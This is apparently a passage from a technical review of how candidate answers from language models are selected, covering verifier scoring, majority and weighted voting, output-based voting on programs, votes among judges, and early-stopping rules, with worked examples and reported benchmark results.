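In the following example, one candidate in ten is correct and the score has four bins.

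| Bin | Correct, r_c | Wrong, r_w | Total, r | Cumulative, R | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.050 | 0.280 | 0.330 | 0.950 | 15% |
| 3 | 0.029 | 0.011 | 0.040 | 0.990 | 72.5% |
| 4 (highest) | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 10% |

The score is useful over most of its range, since precision rises from 3% to 72.5% across the first three bins. But in every thousand candidates, ten score extremely well, and nine of those are wrong. With N = 10, the highest-scoring candidate falls in bin 3 with probability 0.99^10 − 0.95^10 = 0.306, which adds 0.306 × 0.725 = 0.222 to the probability of success. The next table gives the results for several values of N.

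| N | Bin 1 or 2 is highest | Bin 3 is highest | Bin 4 is highest | Success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 4% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 60% | 31% | 10% | 32% | 65% |
| 30 | 21% | 53% | 26% | 44% | 96% |
| 100 | 1% | 36% | 63% | 33% | over 99% |
| 400 | 0% | 2% | 98% | 11% | over 99% |

The first few dozen candidates help because they make it likely that at least one lands in bin 3. The success rate peaks at about 44% with 37 candidates. After that, each additional candidate mainly raises the chance that at least one lands in bin 4, where nine out of ten candidates are wrong. With 400 candidates, the system does barely better than with one, even though the pool contains about 40 correct answers.

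A threshold would avoid this. If the system accepts candidates in bins 3 and 4 and submits one of them at random, precision is 60%, and success is 24% with ten candidates, 47% with thirty and 60% with a hundred or more. The threshold does worse than the top score when there are few candidates, because it often accepts none, and better when there are many, because it ignores the misleading difference between the two highest bins. This fits Iyengar's finding that the top score beat every threshold he tried on SWE-bench Verified, since he used at most 16 attempts.

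The problem has little effect on ordinary measures of verifier quality. If the nine overrated candidates in every thousand moved from bin 4 to bin 1, the AUC in the example would rise only from 0.77 to 0.78, but success with 400 candidates would rise from 11% to 82%. A small labelled sample won't reveal the problem either, because 200 random candidates would include only about two from bin 4. An operator selecting from hundreds of candidates needs to label the top-scoring ones from pools of that size.

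With real scores, submitting the top-scored answer can be more or less accurate than using a language-model judge, depending on the benchmark. Iyengar examined the combined score that Saad-Falcon and colleagues built from many weak verifiers, applied to answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the top-scored answer was right 86–93% of the time with 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% for selection by language-model judges. On the GPQA science questions, it was right only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single call to a judge.

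The formula also forecasts poorly when the top of the score range is uncertain. Iyengar used it to predict success on SWE-bench with more attempts than he had calibrated it on. When he replaced the observed upper tail of the scores with that of a normal distribution, a 5-point overestimate became a 7-point underestimate. His best version was off by 3.3 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 for a simple power law fitted to the early results.

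### Ranking within a task and across tasks

The top-score rule compares only candidates for the same task, so an AUC pooled over many tasks can overstate how well a verifier will choose among those candidates.

In an extreme case, half the tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 0.9, and half are hard, with a solve rate of 0.1. The verifier gives all candidates for easy tasks one high score and all candidates for hard tasks one low score. The high score goes to 90% of the correct candidates and the low score to 90% of the wrong ones, so the pooled AUC, with ties counted as half, is 0.90. Within each task the AUC is 0.50, so the top-score rule does no better than a random choice.

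Part of this effect appears in real data. In the R2E-Gym attempts, an issue's average score correlated with its solve rate (0.59), which is why the pooled AUC of 0.79 exceeds the within-issue AUC of 0.75. This small difference matters for predictions, since the error in predicting top-score success fell from 4.5 to 3.3 points when Iyengar let each issue have its own average score in his model. The pooled AUC is still the relevant one for deciding which tasks to trust the system with, or which candidates from a mixed pool to read first.

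### Why the rule never abstains

Some candidate always has the highest score, so the rule submits something for every task. In the R2E-Gym experiment, coverage was 64.4%, so all 26 patches were wrong for the other 35.6% of issues. The combined verifier submitted a wrong patch for 49% of issues, and nearly three quarters of those had no correct patch among the candidates. Better ranking can't prevent errors on issues with no correct patch. The system would have to detect that even its highest-scoring patch is probably wrong.

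A system can abstain when the top score is below a threshold, but a threshold that is safe for single candidates may not be safe for the best of many. On hard tasks, a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong candidate with a high score, just as repeated attempts let more wrong programs pass their tests.

An operator should set the threshold using the top-scoring candidates from pools of the same size as those in the deployed system. The scores also have to be informative across tasks, not just within each task. This is a reason to measure discrimination and calibration separately from top-score gains, as Shum and colleagues recommend.

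### Cheaper ranking

Scoring a candidate can take as much compute as generating it, particularly if the verifier is a large model or a long test suite. Removing the obviously bad candidates with a fast filter before ranking the rest can reduce this compute. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) tested this method, which they call staged verification, on short Python programs. On average, it processed programs 11.64 times as fast as running the full test suites and was 8.26% less accurate.

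The filter also made the ranking more accurate. The next table shows their results for CodeContests, where a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 64 programs per problem. A program counts as correct if it passes the full test suite, so the last row is also the coverage.

| Method | Correct submissions | Programs processed per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer alone | 6.3% | 23 |
| First ten tests, then the scorer | 18.1% | 66 |
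| First ten tests, then the most common program | 17.1% | 121 |
| Full test suite | 20.7% | 3 |

The ten tests removed at least 90% of the programs. Those that failed the first test ranked, on average, 65th out of 128 by score, close to the middle, so the scorer had placed many of them above better programs. A syntax check helped little because it removed only about 1% of programs, which the scorer had already ranked near the bottom. A useful filter catches errors that the scorer misses. In the four-bin example, a filter that removed 90% of the wrong candidates from every bin, and no correct ones, would raise the precision of the highest bin from 10% to 53%.

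The method in the third row of the table uses no trained scorer. Once the tests had removed most wrong programs, choosing the most common remaining program was only one point worse than choosing the highest-scored one, and almost twice as fast. On HumanEval it was more accurate, at 92.5% against 90.1%. Orlanski and colleagues conclude that trained scorers are most useful when even a few tests take a lot of time or computing power to run, for instance because each run needs its own software environment, or when many candidates remain after filtering.

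A language model can also be asked which of two candidates is better, instead of being asked for a score. Models that rate solutions one at a time tend to give many of them nearly the maximum rating, so the ratings barely distinguish them. In a comparison, the model has to pick one, and because both candidates are attempts at the same task, the task's difficulty can't distort the result. The disadvantage is that comparisons take more computation, because the model has to read two full solutions each time and 16 candidates form 120 pairs.

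Lin, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *CAPS*, reduce this cost by treating selection as a knockout tournament that becomes more careful towards the end. With 16 candidates, it works as follows:

1. Merge candidates that have the same final answer or equivalent code, and keep one of each.
2. Pair the remaining candidates and show the judge only part of each, such as the first 20 lines of code or the answer and about 300 tokens of reasoning. This takes at most eight comparisons, each costing 10–15% as much as a full one.
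3. Pair the eight winners and show the judge the full solutions, which takes four comparisons.
4. Compare each of the four finalists with every other in full, which takes six comparisons, and submit the one that wins most.

CAPS uses the equivalent of about 11 full comparisons, while an earlier method, V1-Infer, uses about 48. CAPS also has an optional step that readmits a candidate that lost narrowly in the early rounds. Lin and colleagues tested both methods on 20 combinations of models and benchmarks, with each model judging its own solutions. On average, the first solution was correct 37.7% of the time, the one with the highest individual rating 40.6%, V1-Infer's choice 46.5% and CAPS's choice 48.2%. CAPS used 25% as many judging tokens as V1-Infer on code and 50% as many on mathematics.

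The average advantage of CAPS over V1-Infer is small, and the two mathematics benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes a result by 3.3 points. The evidence that CAPS reduces cost is stronger. Showing the judge full solutions at every stage raised accuracy by only 0.6 points on the two benchmarks tested, at about four times the cost. However, partial views hurt some models. One model depended on the full chain of reasoning to judge mathematics. With partial views, its accuracy on individual pairs fell from 82% to 74%, and V1-Infer made better selections than CAPS. Comparing a judge's accuracy on partial and full solutions, using a small labelled set, shows in advance whether partial views are safe to use.

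### Does the verifier select or solve?

When the verifier is itself a capable model, a gain from selection may mean that it recognised the best candidate, or that it solved the task itself and picked the candidate that matched its own answer. In the second case, the operator could ask the verifier directly instead of generating candidates.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests whether a verifier selects among candidate answers or solves the question itself, using multiple-choice questions about videos. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each question eight times, then a second model, the verifier, received the video and the candidates and chose an answer. The researchers also ran the verifier without the candidates, and called the difference between its accuracy with and without them the Selection Increment. Because the verifier could submit an answer that was not among the candidates,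 they also rescored the results to count a correct answer only if it was one of them.

On the 1,837 questions of Video-Holmes, a single answer was right 55.6% of the time and the majority vote 58.9%. Coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct candidate, was 78.8%. The best verifier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 62.0%. It scored 54.1% without the candidates, so seeing them helped. But its 3.1-point lead over the majority vote was not statistically significant under the stricter scoring after a correction for multiple comparisons.

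A much weaker verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, had a far larger Selection Increment. Its accuracy rose 19.3 points, from 32.5% without the candidates to 51.8% with them. That accuracy was still 7.1 points below the majority vote, and below the 55.6% expected from choosing a candidate at random. Random choice would have scored 23.1 points above the verifier's own answers. A large increment is therefore not evidence of skill in choosing, because it can occur simply when the candidates are better than the verifier's own answers.

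TempCompass, a benchmark of shorter questions about time and motion, showed the opposite pattern. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 beat the vote by 7.9 points (87.2% against 79.2%), but this doesn't show that it selected well, because it did another 1.1 points better without the candidates. On VRBench, the vote was already right 91% of the time, and neither of the two strong verifiers matched it.

The weakest verifier, Phi-3.5-Vision, also favoured answers by their position in the list. On EgoSchema, which has five options per question, it chose the first option 4 to 8 percentage points more often than that option was correct. For the stronger models, the gap was at most 1.4 points. Phi-3.5-Vision showed this bias only when it replied with a bare letter instead of the requested answer format.

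Both controls take little compute compared with generating the candidates. Measuring the vote's accuracy on a labelled sample needs no further model calls, and the Selection Increment needs one extra call per question. *Selecting or Solving?* recommends skipping the verifier where the vote is already near its ceiling, and otherwise trying one that is clearly stronger than the generator and from a different model family. If that verifier's selections don't beat the vote, the operator should use either the vote or the verifier's own answers, whichever is more accurate. The TempCompass result suggests checking the verifier's own answers even when its selections do beat the vote, since there the verifier alone was more accurate than the full system and used less compute.

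## Taking the majority answer

The verifiers in the video experiments often failed to beat a majority vote, which submits the most common final answer. The method became popular as self-consistency, a name Wang, Wei and colleagues gave it in 2022 when they applied it to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, so an answer's total probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in it. Counting the final answers of many candidates estimates these totals. The method works if correct reasoning tends to lead to one answer while mistakes are spread across many different answers.

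Scorio's voting functions ignore candidates without a readable answer and compare the rest by simple equality. An operator therefore has to convert equivalent answers such as 1/2 and 0.5 to a common form first, or votes for the same correct answer will be split.

### The plateau on MATH

Brown and colleagues generated 10,000 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which solves 27% of them on an average attempt. When Iyengar reanalysed the data in 2026, majority-vote accuracy levelled off near 43%, while coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, reached 98%. On about 70 problems, the correct answer therefore appeared among the 10,000 solutions but lost the vote.

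Brown and colleagues also tried two methods that use a reward model: submitting the top-scored solution, and weighting each vote by its score. All three methods stopped improving at around 100 solutions. Between 100 and 10,000 solutions, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the method that improved most went from only 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra coverage comes from problems where correct answers are rare, so finding a few of them doesn't change which answer is most common.

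Even a good verifier would struggle to identify those rare correct answers if they were lucky guesses. To check whether they were, Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's solutions to GSM8K problems that reached the expected answer. The reasoning was valid in more than 90% of them. On problems with a solve rate of 10% or less, it was valid in 11 of 15, and three of the other four were solutions to a single problem whose official answer was wrong. At least on this easier benchmark, the written reasoning therefore contains evidence of correctness that a vote on final answers doesn't use.

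### Why more votes can make failure certain

Suppose a model answers each of two problems correctly 40% of the time. On the first, three wrong values each make up 20% of its answers. On the second, one wrong value makes up 45% of its answers, and the remaining 15% all differ from one another. The table shows how often the vote is correct, with ties broken at random.

| Candidates | Wrong answers split 20/20/20 | One wrong answer at 45% | Coverage on either problem |
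|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 62% | 43% | 99% |
| 100 | 99% | 29% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 4% | over 99% |

The two problems have the same solve rate and coverage, but voting almost always succeeds on one and almost always fails on the other. As the number of candidates grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. The vote therefore converges to the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct.

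How quickly the vote settles depends on the gap between the leading answers. If the model gives one answer with probability a and another with probability b, the first answer's lead after N candidates averages N(a − b), with a standard deviation of √(N(a + b − (a − b)²)). With 100 candidates, the correct answer leads each scattered wrong answer by 20 votes on average, give or take 7.5. It trails the 45% answer by 5, give or take 9.2, so it still wins fairly often. The average lead grows in proportion to N, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so chance matters less as candidates are added. For the more common answer to be ahead 95% of the time, a gap of 20 points takes about 40 candidates and a gap of 5 points takes about 900. Many votes therefore need only a few candidates, and a system can stop generating once the lead is unlikely to be reversed.

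With unlimited candidates, voting always selects the model's most common answer to a problem. Its accuracy on a benchmark therefore levels off at the share of problems on which that answer is correct.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for majority decisions is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that an odd number of voters choose between two options and that each is right with probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, adding voters raises the probability that the majority is right toward 1. With p = 0.6, the majority is right 75% of the time with 11 voters and 98% of the time with 101. If p is below one half, adding voters lowers the majority's probability of being right toward 0.

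Candidates that a model generates separately for the same problem are independent of one another, as the theorem assumes. Its reasoning therefore applies to that problem, but not to the model's average accuracy over many problems.

For example, a model might be right 90% of the time on the easier half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the harder half. A single answer is right 60% of the time on average, but a large vote is right on the easier half and wrong on the harder half, so its accuracy is 50%. Applying the theorem to the 60% average would wrongly suggest that a large vote is almost always right. If one candidate is wrong, the question is probably from the harder half, so the chance that the next candidate is also wrong is 62.5% instead of 40%. Earlier work that Iyengar cites found that voting accuracy can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows, depending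 on the mix of easy and hard questions.

Collecting votes from several models helps only if the models fail on different problems. The solve rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems have a correlation of 0.80, and there are 38 problems that each model solves less than 5% of the time. Iyengar estimated that drawing candidates from both models would add 1.6 points to an accept-or-reject system, compared with 5 points if the models failed independently. He did not test a vote across models, which would also depend on whether the models give the same wrong answers.

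### Weighting votes by score

If a verifier is available, the system can give more weight to candidates with higher scores. Each answer z receives the total weight of the candidates that gave it,

W(z) = Σ w_i, summed over all candidates i whose answer is z,

and the system submits the answer with the largest total. If every weight is 1, this is a plain majority vote. The simplest alternative is to use the score itself, so that w_i = s_i. Scorio also offers the weight

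w_i = exp(s_i / T),

in which the operator chooses the temperature T. At a very high temperature, all weights are close to 1 and the result is a plain vote. At a temperature close to zero, the highest-scored candidate outweighs all the others combined, and the result is top-1 selection.

Suppose three candidates answer 12, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4, and one answers 15, with a score of 0.9. Adding up the scores gives 1.3 for 12 and 0.9 for 15, so 12 wins. If each candidate is instead weighted by exp(score/T), where T is the temperature, 12 wins by 4.6 to 2.5 at T = 1, but 15 wins by 90 to 27 at T = 0.2. The winner changes at about T = 0.42. An operator has to choose T using labelled examples, because the best value depends on how reliable the scores are.

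Weights based only on a candidate's rank don't require calibrated scores, but log-odds weights need scores that work as probabilities. Log-odds weights are negative for candidates below a chosen threshold, so a low-scoring candidate counts against its own answer. A filtered vote counts only the top-scoring candidates, as Cobbe and colleagues did when they let a few of the highest-scoring solutions to each word problem vote.

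An answer's total weight is proportional to its share of the candidates multiplied by their average weight. A correct answer with a 40% share therefore beats a wrong one with 45% if its average weight is more than 1.125 times as high, which even a slightly informative verifier can achieve. But if the correct answer has a 1% share and a wrong one has 50%, the ratio has to exceed 50. This helps explain why weighting by a reward model did not remove the plateau on MATH. The correct answer also has to outweigh the particular wrong answer in the lead, which a verifier may rate much more highly than wrong answers in general.

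### When most candidates are wrong

A verifier can help most when the majority answer is wrong, but it can also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one. Korman (2026) measured both effects in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, generated 32 candidates for each question. Korman kept only the questions with at least one correct and one wrong candidate, because the choice of selection rule makes no difference on the rest.

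Korman trained a second model, the verifier, to reconstruct the first model's reasoning from a question and its answer. The verifier's score for a candidate is the average log-probability of the candidate's reasoning given its answer, so a high score means the reasoning and answer fit together well. Training also rewarded the verifier for giving higher probabilities to reasoning that led to correct answers. The two tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, in which the model must combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

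| Questions | Number | Majority vote | Highest verifier score | Random candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, most candidates correct | 2,096 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 81.6% |
| Countdown, most candidates wrong | 1,387 | 38.8% | 92.9% | 19.6% |
| GSM8K, most candidates correct | 331 | 99.7% | 92.7% | 84.8% |
| GSM8K, most candidates wrong | 141 | 19.3% | 38.3% | 21.7% |

Voting did twice as well as a random choice on Countdown, despite Korman's claim that it can do no better when most candidates are wrong. Presumably, the wrong answers often differed from one another and so split the vote.

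On Countdown, the verifier corrected most of the vote's mistakes and replaced almost none of its correct answers with wrong ones. However, a short program can check a Countdown answer by evaluating the expression, so the task doesn't need a trained verifier. GSM8K is the more realistic test. There, the verifier was right on about 27 questions that the vote got wrong, and wrong on about 23 that the vote got right. Overall, the verifier answered 76.5% of the questions correctly and the vote 75.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

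The exchange was worse in an audit of workflow planning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, used DisasterBench, a benchmark in which a model plans how to analyse a disaster by choosing among 26 tools, such as flood mapping and damage assessment, and specifying which results each tool receives. Two plans count as votes for the same answer if they are identical after a program has standardised their format. The main comparison covers nine sets of candidate plans that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B generated for the same 183 tasks.

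A correct plan won the vote in 1,141 of the 1,647 cases. In another 231, a correct plan was among the candidates but lost. Chen and colleagues examined 60 lost votes and found that the winner had a real planning error in 57 of them. The other three winners differed from the official plan only in the order of independent steps. In one case, a plan with the wrong tool won by 22 votes to 2.

Repeating the vote seldom helps, because it usually repeats the same mistakes. In two separate runs with Qwen3.5-9B, both votes chose a wrong plan on 25 tasks, and on 24 of those they chose the same one. Changing the prompt can change the outcome. One wrong plan received 25 of 32 votes from GPT-4o-mini with one prompt but only one vote with another, so a large share of the votes isn't a reliable reason to trust the winner.

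Chen and colleagues then gave a language model the tool specifications and the three plans with the most votes, and let it overrule the majority. In 181 of the 231 lost cases, a correct plan was among the three. The model chose a correct plan in 90 of them, compared with about 66 expected from random choice. But it also overturned 175 correct majority decisions, and the overall result was worse in eight of the nine sets.

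The verifier was better than chance but still did harm, because the majority was usually right. There were 90 corrections to gain, so overturning more than 8% of the 1,141 correct decisions would cause a net loss, and the verifier overturned 15%. Letting it intervene only when the vote was close removed most of the harm but produced no reliable gain. The best cutoff, chosen after seeing the results, added four correct cases. When Chen and colleagues instead chose the cutoff on some runs and applied it to another, the result was a net loss of one correct case.

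The audit covers one benchmark and reuses the same tasks in all nine sets, so its counts are less precise than they look. A stronger verifier might do better. An operator can test this by counting corrections and wrongful reversals on labelled tasks, including those the vote already got right.

### Voting on programs

Two correct programs for the same task usually have different code, so a vote on the code itself would give each program only one vote. The system can instead run all the programs on the same inputs and group them by their outputs. It doesn't need to know the correct outputs, which can be as hard to produce as a correct program.

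Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, give each program one point for every input on which its output is the most common one. If v_ij is the number of programs that produce the same output as program i on input j, the score of program i is

s_i = the number of inputs j for which v_ij is the largest value that any program has on that input,

and the system submits the program with the highest score. The next table applies this to five programs for the HumanEval problem of returning only the positive numbers in a list.

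| Program | Output for [1, −2] | Output for [0, 3] | Output for [2.5, −1] | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct programs | [1] | [3] | [2.5] | 3 each |
| Keeps zero | [1] | [0, 3] | [2.5] | 2 |
| Drops decimals | [1] | [3] | [2] | 2 |
| Removes minus signs | [1, 2] | [0, 3] | [2.5, 1] | 0 |

The two correct programs win, though they are a minority of the five, because the wrong ones fail on different inputs. With only the first input, four programs would have tied. The inputs have to expose the differences between programs, and random inputs often miss the unusual cases on which wrong programs fail. On problems from the USA Computing Olympiad (USACO), Ma and colleagues found that voting with 16 inputs from the official tests worked much better than voting with 64 random ones.

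They therefore trained a model to search for informative inputs. The model receives two candidate programs, runs them, and writes a generator for an input on which their outputs should differ. During training, the reward was 1 if the outputs differed, 0 if they matched and −1 if the input was invalid. The table shows the share of problems solved when a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 64 programs for each problem.

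| Benchmark | Random program | Highest reward-model score | Vote, random inputs | Vote, searched inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 61.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 29.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 13.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeForces | 33.2% | 32.8% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

Voting on outputs beat the reward model on all five benchmarks, even with random inputs. On three of them, the program the reward model scored highest did worse than a random program.

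The method works less well on problems that allow several correct outputs, because correct programs may then end up in different groups. Such problems are common enough to matter. Brown and colleagues checked 122 CodeContests problems and found 35 on which supposedly correct solutions failed the official tests. One reason was that the tests accepted only one particular output where the problem allowed others.

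Voting on programs has the same basic limit as voting on answers. In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) grouped programs that behaved the same way on every input, then sorted problems by how the correct group ranked in size. Voting worked well when the correct group was the largest. Its accuracy dropped sharply when that group ranked second, and it failed when the group ranked third or lower.

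Yoshiyama and colleagues propose changing the model's answers instead of the selection rule. For each target problem, their system writes related practice problems and trains the model on them. This training preserved some accuracy even when the correct group had ranked third or lower. It barely helped on problems that the original model solved at most 10% of the time.

### Votes among judges

A system can also use a vote to decide whether to accept a single candidate. It collects verdicts from several language-model judges, or from several calls to the same judge, and accepts the candidate if most are positive. Researchers use such votes as a baseline for checking proofs, for example. Unlike a vote among answers, which fails when the model's most common answer is wrong, this method fails when most verdicts favor a wrong candidate.

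Iyengar derives the condition under which additional judge calls do harm. Let T_k be the share of correct candidates that a majority of k calls accepts, and F_k the share of wrong ones, where k is odd. For a single call, these are the recall and the false positive rate. The precision ceiling with k calls is

p·T_k / (p·T_k + (1 − p)·F_k),

where p is the solve rate. For a given task, the ceiling depends only on the ratio of F_k to T_k. Using k calls instead of one therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

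F_k / F_1 > T_k / T_1,

which means that voting increases the acceptance of wrong candidates by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Voting can increase wrong acceptances because it makes the more likely verdict on each candidate even more likely. If each call has a 75% chance of accepting a wrong candidate, a majority of three calls accepts it 84% of the time and a majority of nine 95% of the time. In Iyengar's example, 60% of wrong candidates are this convincing, and a call accepts each of the others only 5% of the time. The judges always accept 90% of the correct candidates and always reject the other 10%, so extra calls can't raise recall. With a solve rate of 0.4, the ceiling is 56% with one call, 54% with three and 51% with nine, and it approaches 50% as calls are added.

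Precision can rise even when a vote accepts more wrong candidates than a single call does. If each call instead has a 60% chance of accepting any correct candidate, for example, a large enough vote accepts all of them, and the ceiling rises from 46% to 53%.

Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight language-model judges, picking a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, replacing one call with the majority verdict of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. The acceptance of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026, so the condition held. This happened because the judges made the same mistakes. On a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer. If each judge had accepted wrong answers independently at the average rate, that share would have been about 15%.

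Nine calls had little practical effect on MATH-500. They lowered the precision ceiling on 61% of the tasks, but the average ceiling hardly changed, and the success rate moved by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. The extra calls helped on the GPQA science questions, because the judges' mistakes overlapped less. With nine calls, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

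Those gains don't account for the number of calls used. When Iyengar fixed the total budget and counted a judge call the same as a new candidate, always using nine calls was 1.7 points worse than the best allocation on MATH-500 and 3.8 points worse on GPQA. Always using one call was only 0.1 points worse on MATH-500 but 2.6 points worse on GPQA. A single call was therefore nearly optimal for the mathematics problems. The science questions benefited from some repeated judging, but less than nine calls for every candidate.

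## Stopping generation early

A system that always draws the same number of candidates uses as much compute on a task whose second candidate is excellent as on one where every candidate is poor. Early stopping avoids some of this waste. After each candidate, the system weighs the likely benefit of drawing another against the compute required, and stops when the benefit no longer justifies it. Economists solved a simple form of this problem in the 1970s, and the newer stopping rules for language models adapt their solution.

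### Pandora's box

The economist Martin Weitzman described a searcher who faces several closed boxes, each containing a prize, and pays a fee to open each one. The searcher knows the fees and how likely each prize is, opens as many boxes as seems worthwhile, and keeps the best prize found. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) applies this problem to language models. Opening a box means generating a candidate, the prize is the candidate's score, and the fee is the computation it takes to generate. If one model generates all the candidates for a task, the boxes are identical and the system can open any number of them.

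For identical boxes, the best strategy is a fixed threshold. Let v be the score of a new candidate and c the price of drawing it. The threshold τ is the score at which the expected gain from one more draw equals its price:

E[max(v − τ, 0)] = c

The system keeps drawing while its best score is below τ and submits the best candidate once that score reaches τ. It never needs to plan more than one draw ahead. While the best score is below τ, the next draw is worth making even if it is the last. Once the score is above τ, the next draw isn't worth making, and later draws won't be either, because the best score can only rise and leave less to gain.

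Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw costs 0.005. If the best score so far is u, a new candidate beats it with probability 1 − u, by (1 − u)/2 on average. The expected gain is therefore (1 − u)²/2, and setting this equal to c gives

τ = 1 − √(2c) = 1 − √0.01 = 0.90.

One candidate in ten scores above 0.90, so the search takes ten draws on average. The winning score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.90 and 1, so its mean is 0.95. Subtracting 0.05 for the ten draws leaves 0.90.

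A fixed batch of N candidates has a mean best score of N/(N + 1), so it needs 19 draws to reach a mean of 0.95. With this penalty per draw, the best fixed batch size is 13, which leaves a mean score of 0.864 after the penalties are subtracted. The threshold does better because the search stops as soon as a candidate scores high enough. About half of the searches end within seven draws, while one in seven takes more than 19.

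| Price per draw | Threshold | Average draws | Mean best score | Fixed batch with the same mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 0.005 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.00125 | 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 39 |
| 0.00005 | 0.99 | 100 | 0.995 | 199 |

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) shows that the saving in draws relative to a fixed batch of N is 1/2 − 1/(2N), which is less than half. This limit applies to any continuous score, not only evenly spread ones, because we can replace each score with its percentile among all the candidates the model might produce for that task, and percentiles are always evenly spread. If quality means a candidate's percentile, no stopping rule can match the average quality of a fixed batch with fewer than half the draws.

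### When the score distribution is unknown

Weitzman's rule requires knowing the distribution of scores, which a system doesn't know for a new prompt. It can't reuse a threshold from other prompts, because reward models give very different ranges of scores to different prompts. A score of 5 might be exceptional for one prompt and mediocre for another. The system therefore has to learn the distribution from the outputs it generates for that prompt. A high score then both improves the best candidate so far and suggests that the model can produce better ones.

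Kalayci and colleagues deal with this by stopping only when the best score exceeds an optimistic estimate of the threshold. If the estimate is too low, the search ends and the mistake is permanent. If it is too high, the system makes a few extra draws, which also improve the estimate. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a minimum number of candidates and score them.
2. Fit a curve to the scores above the median, since only the upper end of the distribution matters for finding a better candidate. The curve is an exponential distribution, fitted to the exponentials of the scores.
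3. Use a cautious version of the curve to estimate the 99th percentile of the scores, which serves as the benchmark for a good answer on this prompt.
4. Convert each score into an acceptance rate, which is 1 at or above the benchmark and falls below it. An answer one point below the benchmark has a rate of 0.54, and an answer two points below has 0.24.
5. Use an optimistic version of the curve to compute the threshold. Stop if the best acceptance rate has reached it, and otherwise draw again and repeat from step 2.

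The conversion in step 4 puts the scores for all prompts on one scale, so the operator can set one price per draw for all of them. An operator who doesn't know what price to set may instead set a target, such as an acceptance rate of 0.9.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for assistants, and 100 from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness. Four models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each generated 960 responses per prompt, and two reward models scored them. For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, the algorithm needed 15–35% fewer responses than a fixed batch to reach the same quality, with the largest savings at the strictest targets. When both methods generated the same number of responses on average, the algorithm found the better response more than 54% of the time at most per-response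 penalties, where 50% would mean no advantage.

The fixed method's batch size was matched separately for each prompt, so the savings came from stopping when a high-scoring response happened to come early, not from generating fewer responses for easy prompts. An operator who uses one batch size for every prompt might save more. The experiment measured quality only with reward models, so it doesn't show whether the chosen responses were correct or whether people would have preferred them.

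BEACON, which Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BEACON*, developed, makes a stronger assumption and gets an exact solution in return. It assumes that the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. After three draws it can estimate both, and from then on it needs only three numbers: the best score z, the estimated mean μ and the estimated spread σ. It continues as long as

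h((z − μ)/σ) > c/σ,

where h comes from a table computed once in advance. The table gives the highest price worth paying to continue, in units of the spread. It depends on how far the best score stands above the mean, how many draws the system has made and how many it has left.

The right-hand side grows as the spread shrinks. With a penalty of 0.1 per draw, it is 0.1 if the spread is 1, but 0.5 if the spread is 0.2. BEACON therefore stops early when all the candidates score about the same, whether they are all good or all bad, and continues when the scores vary. One terrible candidate could make the spread look large and prolong the search needlessly, so BEACON replaces extremely low scores with the mean before updating its estimates.

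Wan and colleagues compared BEACON with fixed batches and with voting on three mathematics benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy, with the average number of candidates in brackets. The last two rows use scores from the same 70-billion-parameter reward model.

| Method | Llama 3.2 | Qwen2.5-7B | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 20.0% (1) | 43.0% (1) | 89.0% (1) |
| Majority vote | 28.5% (16) | 50.0% (16) | 92.0% (16) |
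| Vote with early stopping (Adaptive-Consistency) | 27.8% (5.6) | 49.3% (4.6) | 93.8% (3.8) |
| Highest score in a fixed batch | 33.4% (32) | 55.2% (32) | 95.5% (32) |
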